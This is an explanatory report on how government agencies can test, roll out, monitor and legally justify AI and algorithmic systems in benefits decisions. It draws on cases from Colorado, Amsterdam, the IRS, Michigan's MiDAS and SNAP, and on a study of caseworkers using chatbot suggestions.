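Magesh and colleagues argue that the tool would probably help during a surge, when agencies rely on hurried and inexperienced staff. This is plausible but they didn't test it. They also liken the tool's performance to that of an experienced adjudicator working under ideal conditions. That seems too generous, because reviewers preferred the unaided adjudicators' drafts to the tool's.

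The tool may have made the work more consistent. Two adjudicators said it often helped them find topics they would have missed. Without the tool, reviewers strongly preferred other adjudicators' drafts to those two adjudicators' drafts, but with it, the gap disappeared. The result is promising for new staff, but it comes from two people whom the researchers grouped by their survey answers.

Because the claims were old, no claimant or employer answered the new questions, so the trial couldn't show whether better questions lead to fewer rounds of letters, faster payments or more accurate decisions. Newer language models would probably write better drafts, but Colorado would need a trial on live claims to find out whether they improve those outcomes.

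### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried its software on live cases. When a caseworker finds a welfare application suspicious, the city can investigate by requesting bank records, summoning the applicant or visiting their home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city wanted to investigate fewer people and find problems in a larger share of those cases, so it built a predictive model, Smart Check, to take over the first screening. Smart Check was trained on 3,400 past investigations. It scored applications on 15 facts, such as the applicant's assets and past benefits, and did not use gender, nationality or age.

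In 2022 Amsterdam tested Smart Check on applications from the previous year. Staff re-investigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged. That share was 30% higher for people without Dutch citizenship than for Dutch citizens, and almost twice as high for people with a non-Western nationality as for those with a Western one.

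The city tried to remove this bias by reweighting the training data. Among applications that deserved investigation, it gave less weight to those from people with non-Western nationalities and more to those from people with Western ones. Among applications that didn't deserve investigation, it did the opposite. The gap nearly disappeared in testing, and internal tests suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. Before the pilot ended, *Researchworthiness*, Amsterdam's entry in a public register, described the model as fairer and more effective than staff.

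In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the reweighted model. The pattern of bias reversed, as the table shows.

| | Nationality wrongly flagged more often | Gender wrongly flagged more often |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch | Men |
| Reweighted model, past applications | About equal | Men |
| Reweighted model, live applications | Dutch | Women |

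Smart Check also failed at its main purpose. It led to more investigations instead of fewer, and it was no better than caseworkers at choosing which applications to investigate.

The extra investigations probably happened because the training data led the model to overestimate how common problems were. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Lighthouse Reports notes that the city could have corrected this by raising the score at which the model flagged an application.

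The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and some of it may have been chance. In the pilot, the model wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 11% of them and 9% of the men, that difference would amount to only 16 more women than men, which chance alone could easily produce. The pilot was too small to show reliably whether the model was biased.

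The pilot also left the city without a good comparison. The Pulitzer Center story says a person reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The city's register may explain the discrepancy. It describes employees checking the applications the model flagged, which is different from screening every application independently.

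The city stopped the pilot in November 2023. Its project manager said the team couldn't "definitely" rule out discrimination, though he and others had wanted about another year to improve the model. The city estimated the project's cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultant. Stopping was reasonable because the model had missed its goals for both fairness and effectiveness. But the city went back to relying on caseworkers, whom its own analysis had also found to be biased.

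Hilde Weerts, a researcher quoted in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says that people can only really identify discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam could at least have limited the harm by testing the reweighted model on new applications before letting it influence real investigations.

### Introducing a system in stages

Magesh and colleagues recommend that agencies introduce software gradually and keep evaluating it, instead of deciding once whether to adopt it. One way to do this is in five stages. The limits in the table are examples, and an agency should set its own according to how much harm each mistake does.

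| Stage | What the software does | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| Backtest | Decides old cases with vetted answers | It wrongly denies more people than staff did, overall or in any group tested |
| Shadow run | Decides current cases, but nobody acts on its answers | Its error rate is more than two percentage points higher than in the backtest |
| Randomized trial | Assists with or decides a random share of cases | It causes serious harm, or shows no worthwhile benefit by the planned end |
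| Limited authority | Approves clear cases in one office, up to a weekly cap | More than 3% of its approvals are wrong |
| Wider use | Takes on more offices and case types, one at a time | Its error rate exceeds the limit set for that type of case |

In a shadow run, adjudicators decide every case as usual while the software records its own answers, hidden from them. Reviewers then vet a random sample of cases, as in a backtest. Leakage is much less of a problem than in a backtest because the software answers before the adjudicator decides. A shadow run also reveals practical faults, such as a new scanner that cuts off the bottom line of every pay stub.

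A test on past cases can't show how people will use the software. Some food-aid offices introduced software robots without properly training their workers. Ho and colleagues report that workers distrusted the robots and redid the robots' work, and that some mistook a robot's notes for those of a colleague who was shirking. The results of a randomized trial would include the effects of such problems.

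The agency can randomize claims, adjudicators or offices. If it randomizes claims, each adjudicator will handle some with the software and some without, so anything she learns from the software may also improve her work on the claims without it. Randomizing offices avoids this, but the agency then needs many offices, because ten offices with 1,000 claims each provide much less information than 10,000 independent claims. Randomizing adjudicators is often a reasonable compromise if they don't share much of their work.

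A live trial should measure the outcomes that Colorado's couldn't, including days to payment, rounds of questions, wrongful denials and appeals. If the trial can harm applicants, someone outside the project should check the results as it runs and have the authority to end it.

The agency should write its stopping rules before each stage and name the official who will apply them. Otherwise, a team that has worked on a system for two years will find it easy to explain away a bad result. If a system fails its shadow run, the agency could repair it and backtest it again on new cases rather than abandon it.

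### How the IRS checked its telephone answers

The agency must also keep measuring accuracy after launch. A useful model is the IRS telephone line, where employees answer millions of tax questions a year. Outside auditors began testing the line's accuracy in 1978. Ho and colleagues report that, in a small sample, GAO found 87% of answers were correct, but only 79% when an employee passed the caller to a specialist.

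Batcher and Scheuren report in *The IRS Test Call Program* that IRS offices also monitored their own calls, and that their accuracy scores were generally very high and at odds with GAO's findings. In 1988 the IRS began a central system of anonymous test calls. According to GAO's *Accessibility, Timeliness, and Accuracy of IRS' Telephone Assistance Program* (1989), GAO made 1,908 calls of its own that tax season. It found that 64% of answers were correct, while the IRS system put the figure at over 70%.

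The two agencies worked together on the 1989 test. Eight callers made 14,876 calls over 11 weeks, using 62 questions with agreed answers. Assistors answered 62.8% correctly, according to GAO's *Monitoring the Accuracy and Administration of IRS' 1989 Test Call Survey* (1990).

Much of the design would suit a test of eligibility software. Many of the questions came from real calls, because the IRS had asked its offices to write down what taxpayers asked. To get credit, an assistor had to ask for any missing facts that affected the answer, so a lucky guess didn't count. (In the Colorado benchmark, language models often failed to notice that such facts were missing.) Callers asked 29 of the questions at every office every week to track changes over time, and used the other 33 to cover more of the tax law.

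The callers who did the scoring also needed checking. In 1988, the accuracy rates recorded by different callers ranged from 64.1% to 90.4% in a given week. The IRS gave the 1989 callers better training and had them discuss problems every day, which reduced the differences. GAO also listened to 577 calls, scored them independently, and found an accuracy rate of 67.2%, close to the IRS's 65.8% for the same calls.

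About two weeks into the 1989 test, the IRS added a looser category of "right" answers and began reporting a higher accuracy rate. At the time, someone who sold a home could postpone tax on the gain by buying and moving into another home within a set time. The IRS would accept, for example, an answer that gave the deadline but left out the need to move in. GAO objected that a taxpayer who followed this advice could make a costly mistake, and the IRS later agreed to report only scores based on the agreed rules. A benefits agency could avoid the same dispute by having an outside body approve any change to how it scores its software.

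### The expert system's 21-point gain

The IRS was also testing software called an "expert system" at its Boston office. It showed assistors which questions to ask and used the replies to guide them to an answer. IRS officials pointed out that Boston's accuracy had risen by 21 percentage points between the 1989 and 1990 tax seasons.

GAO's *TSIS Needs Further Testing* (1991) found that Boston's gain was poor evidence for the software. Three offices without it improved by about as much, and accuracy across all offices rose 14 points, from 63% to 77%. Subtracting that rise from Boston's gain leaves only 7 points. Each office's 1989 figure had a margin of error of about 5 to 6 points. If the 1990 margins were similar, the margin for a change between the two years would be 7 to 9 points, so even the remaining gain could have been chance.

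When the software covered the question and the assistor used it properly, every answer was correct. But it couldn't answer about 62% of taxpayers' questions, and when assistors used it incorrectly or neglected to use it, they were right only 43% of the time. Assistors also handled fewer calls, down from 15.1 an hour each to 11.7. A test of the software alone would have missed both the assistors' mistakes in using it and the slowdown.

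The Dallas test of a second tool, which let assistors search tax publications on a computer, had a proper control group, but its result still depended on the measure. On the project team's own measure, assistors were right almost 94% of the time with the tool and about 90% without it. In the official test calls, they were right 76% of the time with it and over 86% without it. The team preferred its own measure because it used a larger sample of real calls, while GAO trusted the official one because experts had carefully reviewed its questions and answers. The IRS could have avoided this argument by choosing the main measure before the test.

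The White House budget office refused the $41 million the IRS had requested to expand the project, and the IRS decided to do more testing. Accuracy kept rising anyway, reaching 88% in 1992. GAO's *Improvements in IRS' Telephone Assistor Accuracy* (1992) attributes the improvement mainly to closer attention from managers and a standard reference guide. The IRS reported 91.4% accuracy in 2023, according to Ho and colleagues.

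### What to measure after launch

Ho and colleagues note that no comparable system checks state phone lines for unemployment and food aid. When independent researchers called unemployment agencies in 2021, fewer than 40% of their calls reached a person.

An agency that uses AI could run its own version of the IRS calls. Every week, it could submit invented claims through the website and software that applicants use, then compare the decisions with answers that experts had already agreed on. It would repeat some claims every week and replace the others regularly, so that the developer couldn't tune the software to a fixed set. If an update caused the software to misapply the rule on past earnings, the repeated claims would probably reveal the error within days.

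Reviewers also need to check a random sample of the software's decisions to learn how often it is wrong about real people. Wisconsin's unemployment agency failed to do this for its model. Agencies have to track wait times, abandoned applications and appeals for each major group of applicants.

Regular checks will sometimes produce false alarms. Suppose reviewers check a new sample every month and raise an alarm if the error rate is so high that it would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Even if nothing is wrong, there is a 46% chance of at least one alarm in a year. The agency could respond to an alarm by quickly drawing a second sample, and suspend the software if its error rate is also too high. If the mistakes could leave people without food or rent money, it may be better to suspend the software before investigating.

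### One mistake can affect every case

Software can make fewer mistakes than adjudicators and still harm more people when it misapplies a single rule. Suppose 50 adjudicators share 10,000 claims, and a rule about seasonal work matters in 200 of them. If one adjudicator misreads the rule, about four people get the wrong decision, compared with all 200 if software deciding the claims misapplies it.

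People who apply again may get the same wrong answer from the software, whereas a different adjudicator might have noticed the mistake. Other states that buy the same product can get the same errors. If the agency checks the software's decisions with another program built on the same language model, both may be wrong in the same way.

On the other hand, an agency can correct software everywhere at once, which is much easier than retraining 50 people. It can then rerun old cases to find everyone the error affected, if it kept the original files and a record of which version decided each case. It also has to act on what it finds. At VA, faults in automated death-benefit decisions continued for years after an analyst reported them.

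A random sample will reveal common errors but may miss rare ones. In a monthly sample of 300 decisions, an error that affects 2% of claims will almost certainly appear, but one that affects 0.1% will appear only about a quarter of the time. The agency therefore also needs invented claims that test unusual rules, and a way for applicants and their lawyers to report patterns of errors.

### Applicants will learn what the software looks for

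Applicants wrote the archived claims for a person to read. Once software helps decide claims, people will learn which statements succeed and tell others, and a backtest can't show how that will change what applicants write.

Some of this advice is good. A worker who quit over a dangerous machine may not know that it matters whether she complained to her boss first. If a website tells her to mention the complaint, the agency gets a fact it needs. But the same advice can help someone who never complained make a false claim.

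Suppose the software approves any claim that includes a particular statement. At first, 500 of every 10,000 claims include it, and it is false in 10% of them, so the software wrongly approves 50 claims. A year later, 2,000 of every 10,000 claims include it, and it is false in half of them, so the software wrongly approves 1,000, even though nobody has changed it.

Employers can also learn what works, perhaps faster than workers, because a large company answers many claims while a worker may file only one. Applicants who don't know the right words, or who write in a second language, may be denied even if they qualify.

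To watch for this, an agency can track how often common statements appear and check a random sample of them against outside evidence, such as emails or safety reports. If a statement becomes more common and less reliable, the software should stop treating it as sufficient. The software could instead ask for specifics that people can check, such as the date of the complaint and who received it. This would be better than keeping the criteria secret, because honest applicants need to know what they have to prove.

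### Keeping some cases for people

After a few years of automated decisions, an agency's recent archive will consist mainly of the software's answers. If the agency uses them as ground truth, it will measure only how well the software agrees with itself. Amsterdam had an early form of this problem when Smart Check replaced the caseworkers' screening, because the city no longer had that screening to compare the software with.

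The agency can fix this by always having adjudicators decide a random sample of new cases. The software also processes these cases, but the adjudicators don't see its answers until they have finished. They should gather the facts themselves, because if they saw only the software's questions and the replies, they would miss any facts those questions didn't cover. A second reviewer then checks some of the cases where the adjudicator's decision matches the software's, and all of the cases where it differs.

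The staff time needed can be modest. An agency with 200,000 claims a year could set aside 1%, or 2,000 claims. If the error rate is about 10%, that sample would give a margin of error of 1.3 percentage points. At forty minutes each, the first decisions would take about 1,330 hours, less than a year's work for one full-time employee. Second reviews and extra cases from small groups would add more hours.

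If adjudicators know which cases are in the sample, they may take unusual care, as Colorado's may have done. Their answers would then be better ground truth but would exaggerate how well people do in ordinary work. As long as staff still handle the difficult claims that the software can't decide, the agency can mix in the sampled claims unmarked.

Applicants in the sample may wait longer than others because a person has to get to their file. The agency should give these cases a firm deadline and, where the law allows, start paying people who appear to qualify while the adjudicator finishes deciding.

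## Must a human decide, and does human review catch errors?

The law may require an agency to keep people involved even when testing gives it no reason to. American law has no general rule that a human must decide every claim, but the Constitution limits how governments take benefits away, and federal rules reserve some decisions for civil servants.

### Notice and a hearing

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids states to take a person's property without "due process of law". In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this rule to welfare payments. New York had been stopping payments first and holding hearings afterward. The Court ruled that people must get notice of the reasons and a hearing before the payments stop, since someone cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing. It also required an impartial decision maker who states the reasons for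 the decision and the evidence behind it.

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Court let the Social Security Administration stop a man's disability benefits after a written exchange and give him a full hearing later. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, didn't depend on financial need, and that these decisions rested mostly on medical reports. To decide how much procedure the government owes someone, courts now weigh three things:

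1. What the person stands to lose.
2. The risk that the current procedure will wrongly take it away, and how much an added safeguard would reduce that risk.
3. The government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard.

Suppose software cuts off food aid, and a human check costs $20 a case and catches 80% of mistakes. The state then pays $250 for each wrongful cutoff it prevents if the software is wrong in 10% of cases, and $25,000 if the software is wrong in 0.1%. A court can't properly weigh the cost of human review against its benefit without some idea of the error rate.

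Neither ruling requires a person to make the first decision. Both concerned people already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has never settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional protection. Statutes protect many applicants instead. For example, federal law requires states to offer a fair hearing to anyone whose unemployment claim they deny.

### Decisions reserved for civil servants

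Ho and colleagues trace the staffing rules for unemployment insurance to 1939, when Congress required states to hire staff on merit after reports that political appointees were delaying payments. States can hire contractors for supporting work, but not for work that is "inherently governmental".

In January 2021 the Labor Department told states that merit staff must advise claimants about eligibility, analyze the facts and make the decision. It added that automated systems must not determine fraud or overpayments. Yet the department's 2012 handbook allows automated decisions on some issues, such as whether a claimant looked for work, if the facts "lead to only one conclusion". A state that follows the handbook may be breaking the later guidance.

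The narrower food-aid rule allows only merit staff to interview SNAP applicants or certify them for benefits. According to a study for the Food and Nutrition Service, the USDA agency that runs SNAP, this means a merit worker must make the final decision on every case, although the regulation doesn't use those words. Ho and colleagues also point out a possible loophole, since the law covers "personnel" and software isn't personnel.

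In practice, the Food and Nutrition Service accepts some automatic decisions. Its *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025) lists approved uses, including software in Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico that processes a household's periodic report when nothing has changed. If the report is incomplete or shows a change, the software passes it to a merit worker. Texas goes further and uses a bot to end benefits when death records exactly match a person who lives alone. The bot sends her a notice that her benefits will end, and she has to prove that she is alive if the records are wrong.

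Those examples use fixed rules. A state that wants to use AI needs the service's approval first. The state has to explain how it will limit bias, monitor accuracy and audit the software's individual actions when someone appeals.

The rules about staff are loosening. In March 2025 the Office of Personnel Management revised its staffing guidance in *Certifying the Use of a Merit Personnel System* (2025), leaving states to choose their own methods where no other law specifies one. SNAP has such a law, and the Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) says the service is still working out how that law fits with the guidance. Meanwhile, states can apply to test using non-merit staff for certification. That could let a contractor's employee do a civil servant's job, but it doesn't settle whether software may do it.

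### How the courts treated MiDAS

People wrongly accused of fraud by Michigan's MiDAS system sued in federal and state court. Neither case produced a final ruling on whether a computer may decide that someone committed fraud.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019), the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Michigan, let a due process claim go ahead. At that stage the court had to accept the plaintiffs' account that MiDAS found fraud without human involvement and that the state then took their benefits without adequate notice or a prior hearing. The judges held that using a computer didn't change the state's obligations to people.

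The trial court, the Eastern District of Michigan, later found that MiDAS's forms didn't adequately tell people they were accused of fraud. But it refused to let the plaintiffs sue as a class. That left four people, none of whom had been receiving benefits that the state then cut off. The state had taken their tax refunds or wages, or refused them new benefits, months or years after sending notices that explained how to appeal.

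In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled for the two agency supervisors who were still defendants. Officials are immune from such suits unless they break clearly established law, and no earlier case had found similar notices and appeals inadequate. The court expressly declined to decide whether the forms violated due process. The claim about automated decisions wasn't part of the appeal.

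The state case went better for claimants. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can seek money from the state for violations of Michigan's own due process clause, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch of government or an adequate remedy already exists. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a right to sue. The third would have kept a test that Michigan's appeals court had often used, and would have found no right to damages in this case. The court held that the allegations, "if proven", would support a claim, and sent the case back. Ho and colleagues overstate this ruling when they describe it as finding that Michigan's untested automation violated due process.

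### Is it illegal to use AI without measuring its errors?

Ho and colleagues argue that the law probably requires agencies to test their software, at least when it meaningfully affects who gets benefits. An agency that doesn't know how often its software is wrong can't weigh the risk of error, as *Mathews* requires. It may also be acting arbitrarily under administrative law, which requires agencies to consider the important aspects of a problem and explain their choices. Under purchasing rules, federal agencies are also supposed to check that what they buy works.

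State purchasing rules are often weaker. California requires an evaluation after information technology contracts worth more than $500,000, but Ho and colleagues found that the form consists of yes-or-no boxes for whether the work was on time, within budget and up to the contract's standards. A contractor could get a yes in every box even if no one counted wrongful denials.

Judges have several reasons to resist the argument. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no existing law explicitly requires agencies to compare AI with a human baseline. Courts are also reluctant to order agencies to conduct particular studies, and judges may know little about running a benefits program or designing a test. In due process cases, they tend to focus on notices and hearings, as the federal judges did in Michigan.

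*Mathews* can be cited both for and against judging a procedure by its overall error rate. The Court wrote that procedures should suit the general run of cases, which supports measuring errors across the whole program. But it also considered reversal rates for disability decisions, which ranged from 3.3% of all decisions to 58.6% of those appealed at one stage, and concluded that such statistics alone rarely show whether a procedure is fair.

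A duty to test only AI would also favor offices that never measure their human decisions. In Missouri, SNAP applicants sued because the state denied them benefits for missing interviews that its understaffed offices made almost impossible to get. One center had a line out the door and a wait of more than two hours. In 2024 a federal judge ordered the state to report its call waiting times and the share of denials caused by missed interviews. Ho and colleagues want this kind of measurement, and in Missouri it addressed a shortage of staff.

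The argument is most persuasive when software can cut off someone's benefits and nobody has tested it. It is much weaker as the basis for a duty covering every use of AI. Courts have been willing to overturn decisions when an agency ignored relevant studies, so an agency that tests its software and ignores the results may be easier to sue than one that never tested it. This gives agencies a reason not to test. Ho and colleagues would reduce the burden by matching the amount of testing to the possible harm and by protecting small pilots that have good safeguards. They would also let agencies without a human baseline build one while the software is running.

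### Federal guidance, Europe and the United Kingdom

The White House budget office's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, already requires federal agencies to test "high-impact" AI and assess its likely effects before using it. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. Agencies must then monitor the system, train the people who use it, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, offer affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply, though their chief AI officers can grant waivers.

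A companion memo on purchasing, M-25-22, tells agencies to test a product before choosing it. Ho and colleagues note that the memo also encourages agencies to require vendors to restore an earlier version if an update performs badly. These memos cover VA and Social Security, but not a state's unemployment office.

Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has generally let people refuse fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. A country can still authorize such decisions by law if it provides safeguards, so automated benefits decisions aren't banned. Having a human sign off doesn't necessarily avoid the rule. In 2023 the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it.

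The EU's AI Act treats software as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide eligibility for essential benefits. High-risk systems must meet requirements for accuracy, record-keeping and human oversight. The people overseeing a system must be able to override it and must be made aware of automation bias. These requirements were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2, 2027.

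The United Kingdom has relaxed its version of the data protection rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 generally permits significant decisions without meaningful human involvement, as long as the organization tells the person about the decision and lets her comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene. Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records, which disability claims nearly always contain.

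All of these rules rely on human review to some extent, so it matters how well reviewers catch mistakes.

### Caseworkers with a chatbot

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, tested how people respond to right and wrong advice from a chatbot. They based their 770 multiple-choice questions on common errors in SNAP quality control data and used California's rules. Some answers depend on easily missed details. For example, an older client can deduct the cost of traveling to a medical appointment, but a younger adult without a disability can't.

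Between May and July 2025, 125 caseworkers from nonprofit groups in Los Angeles each answered 45 of the questions. The researchers randomly assigned 31 of them to work alone and 94 to see a suggestion with every question. The suggestions looked like a chatbot's, but the researchers had chosen them in advance, which let them control how many were wrong.

Caseworkers got 49% right on their own, compared with the 20% to 25% expected from guessing. They got 57% right with suggestions that were 53% to 73% accurate, and 76% right with suggestions that were at least 96% accurate.

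The harm from wrong suggestions is visible in the results for individual questions. The table covers the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion. The last column, calculated from the others, shows how accurate the chatbot would have to be for its help to equal its harm.

| Questions | Right with no suggestion | Right with a correct suggestion | Right with a wrong suggestion | Break-even chatbot accuracy |
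|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

Even a poor chatbot would help caseworkers on hard questions, because their own accuracy was low, but one that was right 75% of the time would make them less accurate on easy questions. These estimates are rough because only four of the questions were easy and the calculation assumes that a chatbot's overall accuracy doesn't affect how people respond to each suggestion. But an agency could use the same method to decide which questions its staff should answer without help.

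### Too much trust and too little

The results for easy questions are a clear case of automation bias. Most caseworkers would have answered correctly on their own, but a wrong suggestion led many of them to answer incorrectly.

The same caseworkers also rejected good advice. Even when every chatbot suggestion was correct, they got only 65% of the hard questions right. Above about 80% accuracy, further improvements in the chatbot helped them less and less, which Gosciak and colleagues call an "AI underreliance plateau".

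Both mistakes seem to have happened because caseworkers couldn't tell good suggestions from bad ones. Their opinion of the chatbot's accuracy was almost unrelated to its real accuracy (a correlation of 0.04). They said they followed its advice about 70% of the time, and how often they agreed with the advice didn't change significantly with its quality. The suggestions didn't save time either. The median answer took 37 seconds with them and 38 without.

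This makes training reviewers difficult. Warning a reviewer that the software makes mistakes might stop her from accepting a bad suggestion, but it might also lead her to reject a good one. Gosciak and colleagues think quoting the relevant rule word for word could help, because a caseworker can check it. They were still studying whether this improves accuracy, and it would work only if caseworkers had time to read the rule. In their experiment, 37% of participants failed a demanding attention check.

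The experiment probably makes human review look worse than it would be in a state SNAP office. These caseworkers help people apply for many programs, and only 4% said they were very familiar with the material. The researchers also asked them not to look anything up. A state eligibility worker knows SNAP better and can consult the manual. But she may have a longer queue, and a real case file is harder to read than a multiple-choice question.

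### When there aren't enough reviewers

Review also takes staff time, which some agencies say they no longer have. In October 2026, Rudolf Rojas, an information technology program manager and security lead at USDA, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable", saying that cutbacks had left the department without enough staff and contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

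Although USDA runs SNAP, Rojas's remark doesn't show that it plans to drop human decisions in the program. He was talking about AI agents and computer security, not about who gets food aid. He wanted agents to have "minimal privileges" and the networks they worked on to be monitored continuously, and he favored regulating AI. Another official at the event, from Customs and Border Protection, supported keeping humans in the loop.

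The shortage he described would still affect benefits reviews. If software proposes 50,000 denials a year and a proper review takes 40 minutes, the agency needs about 20 full-time reviewers. With only five, it could still tell the public that a person decides every denial, but each file would get about ten minutes, which may be enough to read the software's summary but not the documents behind it.

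### Automatic approval with human denial

A common compromise is to let software approve clear cases and send the rest to staff. Wisconsin's unemployment model and VA's death-benefit system both worked this way. This approach fits the court rulings on due process, because an approval takes nothing away from the applicant. It fits the Labor Department's staffing guidance less well, since merit staff are supposed to make all eligibility decisions, including approvals.

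The earlier example of 10,000 applications, from 7,000 people who qualify and 3,000 who don't, can show the drawbacks of the compromise. Suppose the software approves 5,500 of them and is wrong in 3% of those approvals. Staff decide the other 4,500 with the same 10% error rates as before.

| | Staff decide everything | Software approves clear cases |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful approvals | 300 | 449 (165 by software, 284 by staff) |
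| Wrongful denials | 700 | 167 |

The 149 extra wrongful approvals cost about $45,000 a month, at $300 each. In return, 533 more eligible people get their benefits, and many others get them sooner. This is a good trade for anyone who considers a wrongful denial at least as bad as a wrongful approval. A SNAP agency might still refuse it because its payment error rate would rise.

Approval protects applicants less if the agency can later demand the money back. States generally have to recover SNAP overpayments even when the agency caused them. A family that the software wrongly approves could spend the money on groceries and get a bill a year later.

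The example also assumes that staff are as accurate on the remaining cases as they were on the whole caseload. That is optimistic, because the software has handled the easy cases, and the remaining applicants will often have irregular earnings, missing papers or complicated families. Staff would have to wrongly deny 42% of the qualified people in this group before total wrongful denials returned to 700. But a much smaller rise in the error rate could still leave these applicants worse off than before, even while the agency's overall figures improved.

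Reviewers may become stricter because of which files they see. In the full caseload, 70% of applicants qualify, but among the cases the software couldn't approve, only 37% do. Someone who sees only those cases may come to expect a denial and read ambiguous facts as reasons for one. Knowing that the software couldn't approve a case may have the same effect, even if the software makes no recommendation.

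The problem is probably worse if the software proposes denials and is usually right. In visual search tasks such as baggage screening, people tend to miss rare targets more often than common ones, and wrongful denials would be rare here. Suppose the software proposes 1,000 denials, 50 of them wrong, and a reviewer catches 20 of those but also overturns 38 correct denials. Wrongful denials fall from 50 to 30, but the 38 wrongful approvals bring total errors to 68. This review is worthwhile only if a wrongful denial is more than 1.9 times as bad as a wrongful approval.

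An agency can measure how many of the software's errors reviewers catch by mixing invented files with known answers into their queue. With 200 wrongly proposed denials, it could estimate the share caught to within about seven percentage points. It should also include correct denials, so that a reviewer can't get a perfect score by overturning everything. Adding ordinary cases that the software would have approved would keep reviewers from assuming that every file is suspect. If reviewers catch few errors, the agency could give them more time or hide the software's proposal until they have recorded their own answer.

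### Reasons and appeals

Some wrongful denials will get past any reviewer, and the applicant may be the only person who can spot the mistake. To spot it, she needs to know which rule and which facts the agency relied on. If the agency writes, "Our records show that you earned $500 a week in May," she can answer with a pay stub showing that she stopped work in April. She can't respond that way to "Our system identified a discrepancy," because it includes neither the rule nor the facts.

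If a decision came from a predictive score, the agency may have no reason to give for it. A language model can easily write a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the decision was made. The agency should therefore save the rule, the facts and the software version at the time of each decision, so that an appeals judge can check the explanation against the record. A person who appeals also needs a reviewer who looks at the evidence afresh and can change the result.

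An appeal helps only people who know they can make one. Teddy Broe, another plaintiff in the Michigan state case, didn't protest at first, and penalties and interest brought his bill to more than $8,000. He later told the agency that he hadn't received its earlier messages. Before treating silence as agreement, an agency could check whether anyone has opened the message, then try a letter or a phone call.

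A SNAP household that asks for a hearing soon enough can usually keep its benefits until the ruling, though it may have to repay them if it loses. A first-time applicant has no benefits to keep, so she goes without food aid while she waits for a ruling, even if she eventually wins. If an agency has to choose which of the software's proposed denials to review most carefully, there is a good case for starting with those of first-time applicants.
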